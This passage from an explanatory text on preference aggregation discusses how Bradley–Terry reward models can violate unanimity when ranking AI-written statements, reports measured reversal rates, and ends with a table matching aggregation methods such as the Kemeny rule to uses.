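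They also treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. If unanimity is violated, a response can score higher than one that is both more helpful and less harmful. These principles resemble the dimensions of value that Hedden and Muñoz discuss, so the case for unanimity is strong even though no person's preference is at stake.

Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often the failure occurs in real data. They sampled 500 groups of five people, each of which had ranked four AI-written statements. The linear Bradley–Terry reward reversed 2.24% of the unanimous pairs and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. Their own method gives each statement a separate correction that makes the scores respect unanimity, and it penalises weights that would get pairs wrong without the corrections. Without these corrections, which a new statement wouldn't have, the method's weights reversed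 0.44% of the unanimous pairs and 1.7% of the other majority preferences. These percentages come from the same rankings that the researchers used to fit the weights, so they don't show how well the method would rank new statements.

### Choosing a method

The table shows which method suits what the answers mean and how the ordering will be used. It applies when the researcher has removed missing answers and asked separately about values that people can't compare.

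| What the answers mean | Use of the ordering | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments on a common question | Reporting the group's opinion or setting a standing order | Kemeny rule, keeping its ties |
| Judgments on a common question | Choosing between evenly balanced options | Kemeny rule, with strict answers breaking ties only in those cases |
| Judgments treated as evidence of a true order | Estimating which value matters more | A model of people's errors, reported with the size of the difference |
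| Preferences, or importance in respondents' own lives | An order that follows majorities among people who see a difference | No charge for breaking ties, choosing the cheapest result with the most ties |
| Preferences, or importance in respondents' own lives | An order that reflects everyone's positions and shows how large the leads are | Average positions (p = 2), with no margin for ties |
| Preferences, or importance in respondents' own lives | A complete order with no ties | Strict results only, reporting all the closest rankings |
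| Preferences between AI responses | Scoring new responses | A reward model fitted to respect unanimous pairs and tested on new comparisons |
| Unclear | Any | Kemeny rule with and without tie-breaking, reporting every pair whose order changes |
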